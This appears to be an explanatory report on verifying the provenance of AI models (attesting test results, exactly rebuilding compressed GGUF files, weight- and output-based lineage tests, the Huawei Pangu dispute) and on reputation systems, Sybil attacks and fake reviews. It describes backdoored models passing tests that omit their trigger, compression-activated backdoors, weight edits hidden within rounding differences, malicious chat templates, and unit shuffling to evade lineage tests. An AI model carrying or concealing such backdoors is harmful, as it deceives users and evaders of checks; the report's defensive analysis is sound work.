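A developer could also attest to the results of safety tests. Spoczynski and colleagues describe Laminator, which uses protected hardware to sign facts about a model, such as its test results. This would stop a developer from inventing a score or testing a different model from the one released. But a backdoored model could still legitimately get a good, correctly signed score on any test that leaves out its trigger.

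## Can a fine-tuned or compressed copy be tied to its original?

A fine-tuned or compressed copy can often be tied to its original, but not by signatures alone. Someone with the full-precision weights can sometimes rebuild the compressed model exactly, and statistical tests can show that a fine-tuned model shares its origin with another model. Neither method shows that the original is safe.

Even if the developer signed the 16-bit weights and the volunteer signed the clinic's compressed file, nothing connects the two signatures, because their files have unrelated hashes. To link the files, someone has to repeat the compression and compare the result with the volunteer's file.

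### Rebuilding a compressed model

Liu and Tsai investigated whether outsiders could do this for widely used models. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that contained no GGUF weights. For the other 198, they checked whether an outsider could find the full-precision weights, the version of the compression program, the settings used to build that program, and the importance matrix, if there was one. This matrix is a file of statistics that the program uses to determine which weights matter most.

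None of the 198 repositories passed. All of them lacked the build settings, partly because the GGUF format has no field for them. Only 19 model pages named the release of llama.cpp, the usual compression program. The other inputs were easier to find, and up to 148 repositories had both the weights and any importance matrix available.

The result of zero reflects poor record-keeping, and many of the files can still be rebuilt. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by one publisher, who discloses more than most. Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one file exactly. After adding two settings that the pages left out, they reproduced seven of the eight on an ordinary Linux PC and five on an Apple computer.

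One missing setting was the precision of each tensor, or block of weights. The label "Q4_K_M" suggests about four bits per weight, but the publisher had stored some tensors with five, six, eight or 32 bits. Someone rebuilding the compressed model can read these choices from the compressed file. The other missing setting controlled how the compression program rounded numbers.

The eighth file came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts itself to the processor of the machine that builds it. None of the six builds that Liu and Tsai tried matched the file, and the best reproduced 170 of its 339 tensors.

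A complete check must also cover the volunteer's conversion of the developer's weights to a 16-bit GGUF file. Liu and Tsai repeated that step for one model and got an identical file. These trials show that exact rebuilding is possible, but they involved one publisher and a handful of models, so they can't show how often it would work across Hugging Face.

### Why the compiler changes the bytes

The compression program divides the weights into small blocks. For each block, it searches for a good scale and stores every weight as a small whole number to be multiplied by that scale. The search involves many multiplications followed by additions. Some compilers, the tools that turn source code into a runnable program, merge each multiplication and the addition after it into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice.

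A calculator that keeps three significant digits can give two answers for 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60, depending on when it rounds. It gets 0.01 if it rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting, and 0.0088 if it rounds only at the end. When two scales are almost equally good, a difference like this can change which one the program picks, and therefore the stored numbers.

Liu and Tsai compressed the same model on the Apple computer and the Linux PC, and the results differed in three of the four formats they tried. Turning off the merged instruction made all four match, with no measurable effect on how well the model predicted text. llama.cpp does not turn it off by default, and a proposal to do so was still open in September 2026.

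The importance matrix is harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same weights and text, and none of its 186 entries matched the published values exactly. The typical difference was about 0.006%, but using the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The publisher therefore has to share the matrix itself, not just describe how it was made.

### What a signed record would have to list

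Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a list of everything that went into the file:

| Entry | Why a rebuilder needs it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the full-precision weights | It identifies the starting point |
| Precision of each tensor | A label such as "Q4_K_M" doesn't settle it |
| Hash of the importance matrix | Recomputing the matrix gives different values |
| Program release, compiler settings and processor type | They affect rounding |
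| Tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | They are part of the file that people run |

Independent rebuilders could then repeat the work and publish the results in a transparency log, so the clinic would only have to look them up.

Sharif's draft standard covers part of this list. It links the hash of the compressed file to the hash of the source weights, names the compression method, and identifies the compression program by name and hash. Liu and Tsai point out that someone with a different type of computer can't learn from the program's hash how to build an equivalent one. The draft also doesn't require the importance matrix.

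A verifier who skips these details and accepts any rebuilt file that is close enough would leave room for tampering, because two honest builds can differ in about 0.2% of a model's weights. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could hide about two million small edits within such differences in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In one test, they adjusted only the weights for a single word, and the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical checks detected the change, but an exact comparison would have.

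### What exact rebuilding cannot catch

A faithful copy of a model can still be harmful, because an attacker may have prepared the original weights so that the model becomes harmful when compressed. An honest volunteer who compresses it will then produce the harmful version without knowing it, and anyone who repeats the compression will get the same file. Sharif's draft cites a success rate of 88.7% for an attack of this kind. Liu and Tsai tried a published attack on a small model and did not get it to work, so such attacks may take some skill.

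The comparison also has to cover the whole file. Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors, which was enough for their purpose but would have missed both the program Mir2k hid after the last weight and the chat template Mir2k altered. Comparing complete files would expose the hidden program. The template needs a separate check against the developer's version, because a rebuilder who copies the template from the volunteer's file will also copy any malicious instructions in it.

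### Do two sets of weights share an origin?

Rebuilding a fine-tuned model is rarely possible, because few publishers share everything used to train it, and a repeat run would probably give different weights anyway. Researchers have developed lineage tests that don't need the publisher's help.

Tests based on weights rely on the random numbers that training starts from. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, small components that each compute one number, and their order is arbitrary. If two developers start from different random numbers, there is no reason to expect unit 1 in one model to resemble unit 1 in the other. Fine-tuning alters the units but leaves them in place, so unit 1 in the copy still resembles unit 1 in the original.

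Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. They measure how similar each unit in one model is to each unit in the other.
2. They pair up the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. They check whether the paired units occupy the same positions, using a rank correlation. It equals 1 if every unit is paired with the one in its own position and is close to 0 if the pairing is random.
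4. They calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a correlation at least this high between independently trained models. They then combine the p-values from all the layers.

Suppose a layer has only five units, and the best pairing keeps units 1, 2 and 5 in their own positions but swaps units 3 and 4. The rank correlation is 1 − 6*D*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of units and *D* is the sum of the squared differences in position. Here *D* is 1 + 1 = 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Five of the 120 possible orderings give 0.9 or more, so the p-value is 5/120, or about 4%. That is weak evidence, but each block of Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 such units, which makes a coincidence far less likely.

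Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B. For every one of the 69 related pairs, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent. The related models included Llemma, a mathematics model further trained on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. The team also trained two models on the same data from different random starts. The p-values for that pair ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, so training on the same data did not produce a false match.

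### Disguised, pruned and merged copies

A dishonest publisher can easily defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units within a layer and adjusting the connections accordingly. The model's answers stay the same, but its units are no longer in the same positions as the original's.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version, which uses the fact that each unit in these models combines two intermediate values. The test pairs the units of one model with those of the other, once by the first value and once by the second, and compares the two pairings. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related. The test again identified all the related pairs, and its results for the 141 unrelated pairs looked like chance. It even worked after the team retrained individual layers from scratch. But it lacks the first version's mathematical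 guarantee, and a better disguise might still defeat it.

The test can also compare models part by part. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta kept when cutting it down to make Llama 3.2-3B. The team's position-based test also found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which has a different design from Mistral-7B, shared some of its parts. A merged model may have several parents, and *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for this case. It returns a set of models that should include every true relative with a chosen level of confidence, rather than testing one suspect.

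Later comparisons suggest that weight-based methods are less robust when they report only a similarity score. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared Llama 2 with six models made by training it further, and two weight-based scores fell clearly for some of them. Zhu and colleagues had linked three of the six, including Llemma, to Llama 2 with near certainty. The results probably differ because a raw score can fall a long way and still be far higher than independent training would produce, which a p-value takes into account.

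One of the scores in the 2026 comparison could not handle models compressed with the GPTQ method, because GPTQ stores weights in a different form. *AttnDiff* (2026) avoids comparing weights directly. It changes one word in a prompt to create a contradiction, then measures how the model's attention (how much it draws on each earlier word) shifts in response. Models from the same family showed similar shifts. The tester still needs to run the model and see its internal calculations.

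The clinic cannot use any of these tests as a substitute for rebuilding. A compressed copy with a few million altered weights still descends from the developer's model, so a lineage test should report a match. The tests by Zhu and colleagues also cannot tell whether one model is the other's parent, child or sibling.

### Do two models agree too often?

Outsiders can't see the weights of a model offered only through an online service, but they can compare its answers with those of a suspected parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) does this by giving both models the same unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and counting how often they continue with the same token. The sentences have no obvious next word, since almost any model can complete "To be or not to".

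Unrelated models normally agree some of the time, so the researchers also compare the suspect with control models that are not its parents. They conclude that the suspect descends from the candidate only if it agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose a medical model agrees with a suspected parent on 480 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 400. The test statistic, *z*, is the difference between the two rates divided by its expected random variation:

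*z* = (0.48 − 0.40) / √(2 × 0.44 × 0.56 / 1,000) ≈ 3.6

The 0.44 is the average of the two rates, and 0.56 is one minus that average. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 6,000 tests. With only 100 prompts and the same observed rates, *z* would be 1.1 and the gap would occur by chance about once in eight tests, which is too often to support an accusation.

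The researchers tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face, all with four billion parameters or fewer. With 3,000 prompts per model, the method found 80% to 90% of the true parent relationships, and 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct. When the researchers checked one suspected parent instead of searching for one, almost every match was correct. Choosing the most informative prompts reduced the number needed to about 500.

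These error rates depend heavily on the controls. With only four controls picked at random, the share of correct matches fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on the other. Using more prompts doesn't solve the problem and can make it slightly worse, because the method starts to detect real similarities unrelated to descent. For example, neither GPT-2 Medium nor GPT-2 Large comes from the other, but they gave the same next token on 64% of prompts, compared with an average of 33% between pre-trained models in that set.

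Heavy fine-tuning can cause the opposite error, making a derived model look unrelated to its original. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of CodeLlama and its parent, Llama 2, differed more than those of two independently trained models. A publisher could also deliberately alter a model's answers to avoid detection, which Nikolić and colleagues did not test. Output tests are therefore useful for finding possible copies, but comparing weights provides much stronger evidence when they are available.

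### Parents and licences declared on hubs

Most users rely on the publisher to declare which model a copy was made from. Hugging Face lets publishers name the original, but the declaration is optional and can be wrong. Nikolić and colleagues found no authoritative record of which models derive from which to test their method against. They treated an explicit declaration as the most reliable evidence available. Where it was missing, they inferred the parent from names, descriptions or similar weights.

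Even an honest declaration can be ambiguous, because the page for a compressed model may name the original base model rather than the fine-tuned version that the volunteer compressed. For this reason, Liu and Tsai treated their count of 148 repositories with available source weights as an upper limit.

Declared licences are not reliable either. Benjamin Laufer and colleagues studied 1.86 million Hugging Face models in 2025 and found that licences tended to become more permissive from parent to child, often in breach of the parent's terms. James Jewitt and colleagues followed models from Hugging Face into GitHub software the same year. In 35.5% of cases, the software's developers had dropped restrictions by applying a more permissive licence. The clinic should therefore read the original developer's licence as well as the one on the volunteer's page. If the volunteer names no parent, a lineage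 test may be the only way to identify the original licence.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of "upcycling" Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model by Alibaba, to make its Pangu Pro MoE model. Upcycling means copying parts of a finished model into a larger one and continuing the training. Huawei had said that it trained Pangu from scratch.

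Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, based the accusation on four groups of attention weights in each layer. They measured the spread of the weights in each group and plotted it from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Curves also stayed similar to the original model's in known cases of fine-tuning and one documented case of upcycling.

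This is reasonable grounds for suspicion but not proof. The method reduces millions of weights to four numbers per layer and discards their positions, which make the test by Zhu and colleagues so powerful. Twelve models are also too few to show how rarely independent models score above 0.9. Pairs within the Qwen family scored anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, which the paper calls natural variation among models that share training infrastructure and methods, so a high score may not always mean that one model was built from another.

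TMTPost (2025) reports that the accusers also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. The notice suggests that Huawei reused code, but a company can reuse another model's code without reusing its weights.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab also said it had followed the licences of any open-source code it used, but did not name the models it had drawn on, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that HonestAGI later deleted its analysis from GitHub.

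Because Huawei had published Pangu's weights, anyone could run a stronger test by checking whether the individual units in the two models matched by position. A clear match would practically rule out independent training and show that Huawei's account of the training was false. It would not prove a breach of licence, because Qwen2.5-14B's licence allows reuse with attribution. A failure to match would be less conclusive, because Huawei could have shuffled the units.

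### Training on another model's answers

A developer can also copy a model's abilities without using its weights, by training a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. Sharif's draft cites a case from February 2026 in which three AI laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges to extract the abilities of a leading model.

Comparing weights may reveal nothing when a model starts from its own random weights and learns only from another model's answers, because there is no reason to expect its units to line up with the other model's. Zhu and colleagues count two such models as independent. Their test did link DistilGPT2 to GPT-2, but only because DistilGPT2's developers had started from some of GPT-2's weights.

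Comparing outputs is more promising, since distillation is meant to make the copy's answers similar to the original's. But Nikolić and colleagues tested their method mainly on fine-tuned models, so their error rates may not apply to distilled ones. Two developers who trained on the same public text could also end up with similar models without copying each other. The company that runs the original model may find better evidence in its records of which accounts sent it requests.

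## When do reputation systems make strangers trustworthy?

A reputation system makes strangers trustworthy when they would lose more by cheating than they would gain. Customers must be able to notice the cheating, and cheaters must not be able to start again easily under another name. Economists worked out these conditions largely by studying online markets such as eBay, where buyers send money to people they have never met.

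The clinic is in a similar position. It may know which model the volunteer compressed, but it also wants to know whether the volunteer is careful and honest. A record of past uploads can inform the clinic, because a careful volunteer will usually have a better record than a careless one. It can also motivate the volunteer, because someone with a good name has something to lose. A driving test only informs, since it shows who can drive but gives nobody a reason to drive well afterwards.

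The motive to be honest is much stronger when customers share what they know. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) presents students with a model in which traders meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. With 100 traders and public records, honesty is worthwhile if there is at least a 50% chance of another round. If traders remember only their own dealings, the chance has to be about 99%, because a cheat rarely meets the same victim again.

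### The honesty condition

Honesty pays when:

*gain from cheating once* < *future earnings lost* + *cost of a fresh identity*

Suppose an honest seller earns £10 a month and has a 90% chance of staying in business from each month to the next. The seller's expected future earnings are £10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …), or £90. This month the seller could make an extra £50 by cheating a customer, who would notice and tell everyone.

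| Situation | Future earnings lost | Cost of a fresh identity | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can replace an identity | £90 | None available | Yes |
| A fresh identity costs £60, and buyers trust newcomers | £0 | £54 | Yes |
| A fresh identity is free, and buyers trust newcomers | £0 | £0 | No |
| A fresh identity is free, but newcomers earn £60 less in their first month | £54 | £0 | Yes |

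The £60 counts as £54 because there is a 10% chance that the seller leaves the market before having to pay it. In the third case, the seller can cheat every month and lose nothing.

The condition has to hold even for the most tempting sale. A seller with only £90 at stake would steal £500 even if their identity were irreplaceable. *Attacks and Defences* describes how a cheat can build a good score on many small sales, then take the money from one very large sale and return under a new name.

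The remedies in the second and fourth rows also burden honest people. A new seller who expects to earn £100 in total, £10 now and £90 later, still gains £40 after losing £60 at the start. One who expects to earn only £5 a month, or £50 in total, would not join.

### Why free names make newcomers suspect

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation is possible when people can change names at will. In their model, members of a large group meet in random pairs. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. Each name's record is public, but anyone can come back under a new one, and nobody can tell a returning cheat from a newcomer.

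If names were permanent, members could punish anyone who had cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone would cooperate. When names are free, a cheater can escape punishment by taking a new one. The group could threaten to stop cooperating after a single offence, but then one malicious member, or one person who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for everyone.

In a sturdier arrangement, established members cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers cooperate anyway because they will soon be established themselves. If 10% of members leave each round and newcomers replace them, established members need to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers to deter members from starting over as newcomers. The group then loses a share α/(2 − α) of the points that full cooperation would bring, where α is the share of members who leave each round. That loss is about 5% when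 α is 10%, and 11% when α is 20%.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than one that distrusts newcomers. So as long as names are free, honest newcomers have to put up with some distrust. The paper describes how some eBay sellers in the early days of the internet waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but shipped to established buyers at once. Online traders of Magic cards also required the person without a reputation to send first.

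An entry fee can replace the dues, but when some members are much richer than others, a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep poor people out. Friedman and Resnick preferred names that each person can get only once per community. An intermediary checks who the person is and signs the new name without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Nobody can then link the name to the person, but a cheat who loses that name can't get another in the same community. The drawback is that the intermediary must be able to recognise anyone who asks for a second name.

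### One person behind many accounts

A cheat can also use many names at once. Computer networks often protect themselves by giving the same job to several members, which works only if the members are independent. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examined what happens when one party poses as many, and researchers call the false members Sybil identities. Rating systems have the same weakness, since one person can post ten reviews that seem to come from ten satisfied customers.

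A network could test new accounts itself, for instance by setting a puzzle for each one that takes a laptop an hour to solve. But someone with the computing power of 1,000 laptops can open 1,000 accounts in an hour. Unless the network tests all accounts at the same time, someone with just one laptop can open any number of them, one after another.

Asking members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If three members' approval is enough, an attacker with three accounts can admit as many more as they like.

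Douceur concluded that only a central authority can reliably keep out Sybil identities, except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all members having nearly equal resources. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for limiting each person to one identity. In practice, someone has to check people by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive. The authority also has to cancel lost and stolen identities.

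### Scores that start from someone the user trusts

A network that cannot keep out fake accounts may still be able to limit what they achieve through the way it scores members. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) shows that a scoring rule cannot do this if it is symmetric, meaning that scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the members are.

An attacker can defeat a symmetric rule by copying the entire network, with a fake account for every member and a fake rating for every rating. The copy has the same pattern of ratings as the original, so the fake twin of the top-rated member gets the same score as the real one. According to Loiseau, no symmetric rule protects its rankings in every network, even against an attacker who can add only one account.

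The alternative is to measure trust from a member whom the user already trusts. One such rule treats each rating as a pipe and scores a member by the largest flow that can reach them from the trusted member. Suppose the clinic starts from a hospital it trusts, and the attacker's only link to honest members is a pipe from the hospital that carries 2 units. However highly the attacker's 1,000 fake accounts rate each other, none of them can score above 2.

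This protects each score but not necessarily the people who rely on it. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) that many fake accounts can still gain as a group. If members do a favour for anyone who scores 2, the attacker may be able to collect 1,000 favours.

### EigenTrust on four accounts

The best-known algorithm of this kind is EigenTrust. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, where members downloaded files from each other and some spread fakes. It works like this:

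1. Each member subtracts bad downloads from good ones for every other member, and counts a negative result as zero.
2. Each member converts these totals into percentages that add up to 100%. Two accomplices therefore gain nothing by praising each other a million times instead of once.
3. In every round, members pass on their current scores in those proportions, so the opinion of a high-scoring member counts for more.
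4. A fixed share of the total goes to members whom the designers chose in advance as trustworthy.
5. The rounds continue until the scores settle.

In an example network of four accounts, Ana is the member chosen in advance, Ben is honest, Cal is a cheat, and Dot is Cal's second account. Ana gives 80% of her trust to Ben and 20% to Cal, who once sent her some good files. Ben gives all of his to Ana, while Cal and Dot give all of theirs to each other. In each round, 20% of the total trust goes to Ana and the members pass on the other 80%.

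Everyone starts with 25%. In the first round Ana gets 80% of Ben's 25%, which is 20%, plus the reserved 20%, for a total of 40%. In the last column, the reserved share is split equally among all four accounts, which makes the rule symmetric.

| Account | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final score | Final score without a trusted start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40.0% | 32.8% | 41.0% | 18.4% |
| Ben | 16.0% | 25.6% | 26.2% | 16.8% |
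| Cal | 24.0% | 22.4% | 18.2% | 33.2% |
| Dot | 20.0% | 19.2% | 14.6% | 31.6% |

The trusted start moves the two honest members from the bottom of the ranking to the top, but Cal still benefits from the second account, Dot. Without Dot, Cal would have nobody to praise, the algorithm would pass Cal's trust back to Ana, and Cal's final score would be only 8.9%. A trusted starting point therefore makes it possible to resist fake accounts, but resistance also depends on the rest of the rule.

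Cal and Dot have scores only because Cal sent Ana good files. If Ana had given Cal no trust, both would have ended at zero. A cheat therefore has to treat some honest members well before the fake accounts become useful. Kamvar and colleagues report that the algorithm remained effective with up to 70% of members colluding. But the algorithm relies on somebody choosing the trusted members well, and Stannat and colleagues note that a network with such members is not fully decentralised.

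### What a good name was worth on eBay

Sellers on eBay cared about their ratings. Friedman and Resnick mention one who, after a mix-up, sent the buyer a cheque for more than the item's price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. Early studies found that negative comments lowered eBay prices, at least for some products, but found no clear effect from positive ones. Comparing prices across sellers can mislead, because established sellers may also take better photographs or write better descriptions.

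Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment published in 2006. An established seller of vintage postcards sold matched pairs of lots, one under the usual name and one under a new name. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for lots from the established name. The same person supplied both, so this is good evidence that the name itself was worth money.

The premium was small, however, at about £1.60 on a £20 item. A seller who keeps both the goods and the money gains up to £20, so honesty is more profitable only if starting over would lose the seller the premium on more than 12 later sales. That prospect deters a seller with hundreds of sales ahead, but not one who plans to sell a few items and leave.

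The team also compared new sellers with and without one or two negative ratings, and found no difference in what buyers would pay. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu reached a different result in 2010 by following eBay sellers over time. On average, a seller's sales grew by about 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by about 8% a week afterwards. At those rates, a seller starting with 100 sales a week would have about 72 after four weeks of decline, compared with about 122 after four weeks of growth.

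The two results are compatible. The experiment isolated buyers' reactions to a new seller's rating, whereas the later study also captured changes in sellers' behaviour. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first, which suggests that some sellers made less effort after the first one. The later study could not rule out that a seller's other troubles caused both the bad rating and the fall in sales.

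Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left eBay. The honesty condition predicts this, because a seller who is about to leave has few future earnings to lose. Friedman and Resnick had excluded this case by assuming that members don't know when they will leave.

### Why nearly every rating is good

A rating can inform buyers only if unhappy customers give worse ratings than happy ones. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015) found that eBay sellers had 99.3% positive feedback on average, with a median of 100%. A score of 98% was therefore below average, though a buyer might have thought it excellent.

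Many dissatisfied buyers left no rating, so the unrated sales held much of the missing information. Nosko and Tadelis therefore divided each seller's number of positive ratings by the seller's total sales. Suppose two sellers each have 50 positive ratings and no negative ones, but one made 60 sales and the other 100. Both have a public score of 100%, but their scores on the new measure are 83% and 50%. The new measure averaged about 64% across eBay, which left far more room for sellers' scores to differ.

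A later experiment tested the measure in eBay's search results. Buyers were more likely to return to the site when sellers with higher scores appeared nearer the top. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it shows that a platform can know more about its sellers than it tells its customers. The measure worked partly because sellers couldn't see it. If eBay had published it, sellers would probably have pressed every buyer who left no feedback to leave a positive rating.

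Some users withhold negative ratings because they fear retaliation. For years, eBay sellers could answer a bad rating with one of their own, and Friedman and Resnick report that the company's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when it was deserved. In 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers rate buyers negatively. Ratings are also high for more benign reasons. Georgios Zervas and colleagues found in 2015 that nearly 95% of Airbnb properties had an average rating of 4.5 or 5 stars.

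Ratings can also rise over time without any improvement in quality, even if nobody buys or fakes a review. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied an online market for freelance work where public ratings climbed for years. Private ratings, which workers couldn't see, did not rise in the same way until the site began to publish their averages. The researchers argue that employers don't want to harm workers, and that a lower rating does more harm as good ratings become normal. Four stars does little damage when the average is 3.8, but a good deal when it is 4.8.

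Paying people to rate doesn't automatically make them honest. Loiseau gives an example in which half of all sellers are good and satisfy 85% of buyers, while the rest are bad and satisfy 45%. A buyer who has a bad experience should conclude that the seller is probably bad, but there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied. A reward for agreeing with the next buyer would therefore encourage this buyer to report a good experience.

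A method called peer prediction corrects for this. It turns each buyer's report into a forecast of another buyer's report and pays the first buyer according to the forecast's accuracy. In the example, the buyer does best by telling the truth, provided that the others do too. But as with ordinary ratings, if everybody always reports a good experience, nobody gains by being the first to stop.

### Trust seals and stricter badges

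A newcomer without ratings can gain trust by displaying a seal from a trusted organisation. The seal helps customers only if it is harder for bad sellers to get than for good ones. Otherwise, bad sellers have more reason to apply, because good ones can manage without it.

Benjamin Edelman found this pattern in website certification. In a study first presented in 2006, he compared sites that carried the privacy seal of TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, with sites that did not. He judged them by automated tests for problems such as spam and unwanted software. Certified sites were roughly twice as likely to be untrustworthy (about 5.4%, against 2.5% of the others).

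Sites with TRUSTe's seal were worse because of which sites sought and obtained it, not because the seal changed them. TRUSTe checked little and relied heavily on what applicants told it. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, a rival with stricter requirements, were somewhat safer than average.

Studies of eBay also suggest that strict standards matter. In 2009 the company replaced an older seller badge with a "Top Rated Seller" badge that was harder to earn. Xiang Hui and colleagues found that product categories that lost more badges in the change attracted more new sellers, including more of very high and very low quality. When fewer competitors have a badge, sellers without it are at less of a disadvantage, and good newcomers who expect to earn it benefit more from having it.

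Daniel Elfenbein and colleagues compared near-identical listings on eBay's British site and found that the badge increased demand. The effect was greatest where few other sellers had the badge, where competition was intense and where the seller had a short record.

The seals differed mainly in the evidence behind them. eBay could see sales, complaints and ratings, and it withdrew the badge from sellers whose results fell below the standard. A "verified" badge on a model hub would deserve similar confidence only if the hub kept running checks that a bad publisher would fail. Confirming that an account has a working email address would not be enough.

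### Do the results carry over to models?

The eBay results depend on three conditions that models and agent components don't always meet.

The publisher has to expect repeated dealings. A company or volunteer who plans to release models for years has future trust to protect, even if the models are free, because a good record can lead to work, customers or standing among other developers. An attacker has no such trust to protect if they need only one successful upload and can then abandon the account, as Mir2k could.

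The identity also has to persist and stay with the same person. On a hub where accounts are free, users have to treat new publishers with suspicion, which is unfair to honest beginners but hard to avoid. A good reputation also makes an account worth stealing, and the risk of damaging that reputation doesn't deter the thief, because it belongs to someone else. The attacker who took over the axios maintainer's account could exploit the trust the maintainer had built, and the maintainer's reputation suffered the damage.

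Finally, customers have to see the outcome. An eBay buyer knows when a parcel doesn't arrive, but a user may never discover a model's backdoor, and someone whose password is stolen may not connect the theft to a model they downloaded a month earlier. Thousands of satisfied users are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, because most of them would be just as satisfied if it had a backdoor.

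Whether the honesty condition holds depends on how often customers detect cheating. If nobody can replace an identity, the seller in the earlier example gains £50 by cheating and loses £90 if customers detect it. If they detect it half the time, the expected loss falls to £45 and cheating pays. For a flaw that comes to light one time in ten, the expected loss is £9.

Some theoretical work is more hopeful. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that limits the damage from each bad user, and gives an example in which people can barely tell whether someone did them a favour. Faint evidence may therefore be enough if there are many dealings to learn from. But a backdoor that has never been triggered gives users no evidence, so somebody has to test the model for hidden behaviour and publish the results before its reputation can reflect the backdoor.

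## How cheaply are reviews, stars and leaderboards faked?

A fake star on GitHub costs as little as 10 cents, and hired writers have offered hotel reviews for $5. In simulations of Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, a few hundred dishonest votes could raise a model's rank. Fakes cost more when each one requires a real purchase or a traceable identity, but Amazon sellers have gotten around purchase checks.

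These prices matter because a publisher who can buy 100 admirers for $10 loses very little by abandoning an account.

### Five stars and a refund

Amazon sellers use private groups on Facebook and other sites to recruit people who order a product, post a five-star review and get a refund from the seller. Amazon sees an ordinary purchase. Suppose a $25 product costs $8 to make and deliver, and Amazon keeps $5 in fees. The seller receives $20 from Amazon and refunds $25 to the reviewer, so the review costs the seller $5 plus the $8 for the product, or $13 in total.

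For *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio collected data on these groups by hand and then tracked the products on Amazon. Sellers bought reviews for a wide range of products, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. The products' average ratings and review counts rose, but only for a short time.

Sellers may buy reviews at the same time as they cut prices or start advertising, so a rise in sales doesn't by itself show that the reviews worked. The researchers therefore used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy as a natural experiment. Their full study, *The Market for Fake Reviews*, concludes that manipulated ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

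The gains from buying reviews faded within one to two months, according to the researchers' summary, published by the American Association for Physician Leadership. Eight weeks after sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' average ratings had fallen by 6.3% and their sales ranks by 21.5%. A 6.3% fall would take a product from 4.5 stars to about 4.2.

Ratings probably fell partly because the paid five-star reviews had stopped. But the products also began to get many one-star ratings, which suggests that many of the products were poor and that the fake reviews had misled customers. If sellers had mainly used fake reviews to introduce good products, later customers should have been satisfied.

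Amazon deletes many reviews, and in 2019 it spent more than $500 million and employed over 8,000 people to fight fraud and abuse of all kinds. The sellers in the study still got a month or two of extra sales.

### Does requiring a booking keep fakes out?

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) used a difference between TripAdvisor and Expedia to estimate the number of fake hotel reviews without having to identify any particular one. At the time, anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months.

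An independent hotel with a small owner is likely to fake more reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, which has more to lose from a scandal. Suppose independent hotels get five stars in 36% of TripAdvisor reviews and 30% of Expedia reviews, while chain hotels get 31% and 30%. The gap between the sites is six percentage points for independents and one for chains. Differences between the two sites' users should affect both kinds of hotel, so the extra five points for independents are a sign of faking.

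The team estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel had only 37 five-star reviews, so seven more could noticeably improve a hotel's standing. The team also estimated that a hotel next to that kind of independent hotel had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 30 reviews of one or two stars.

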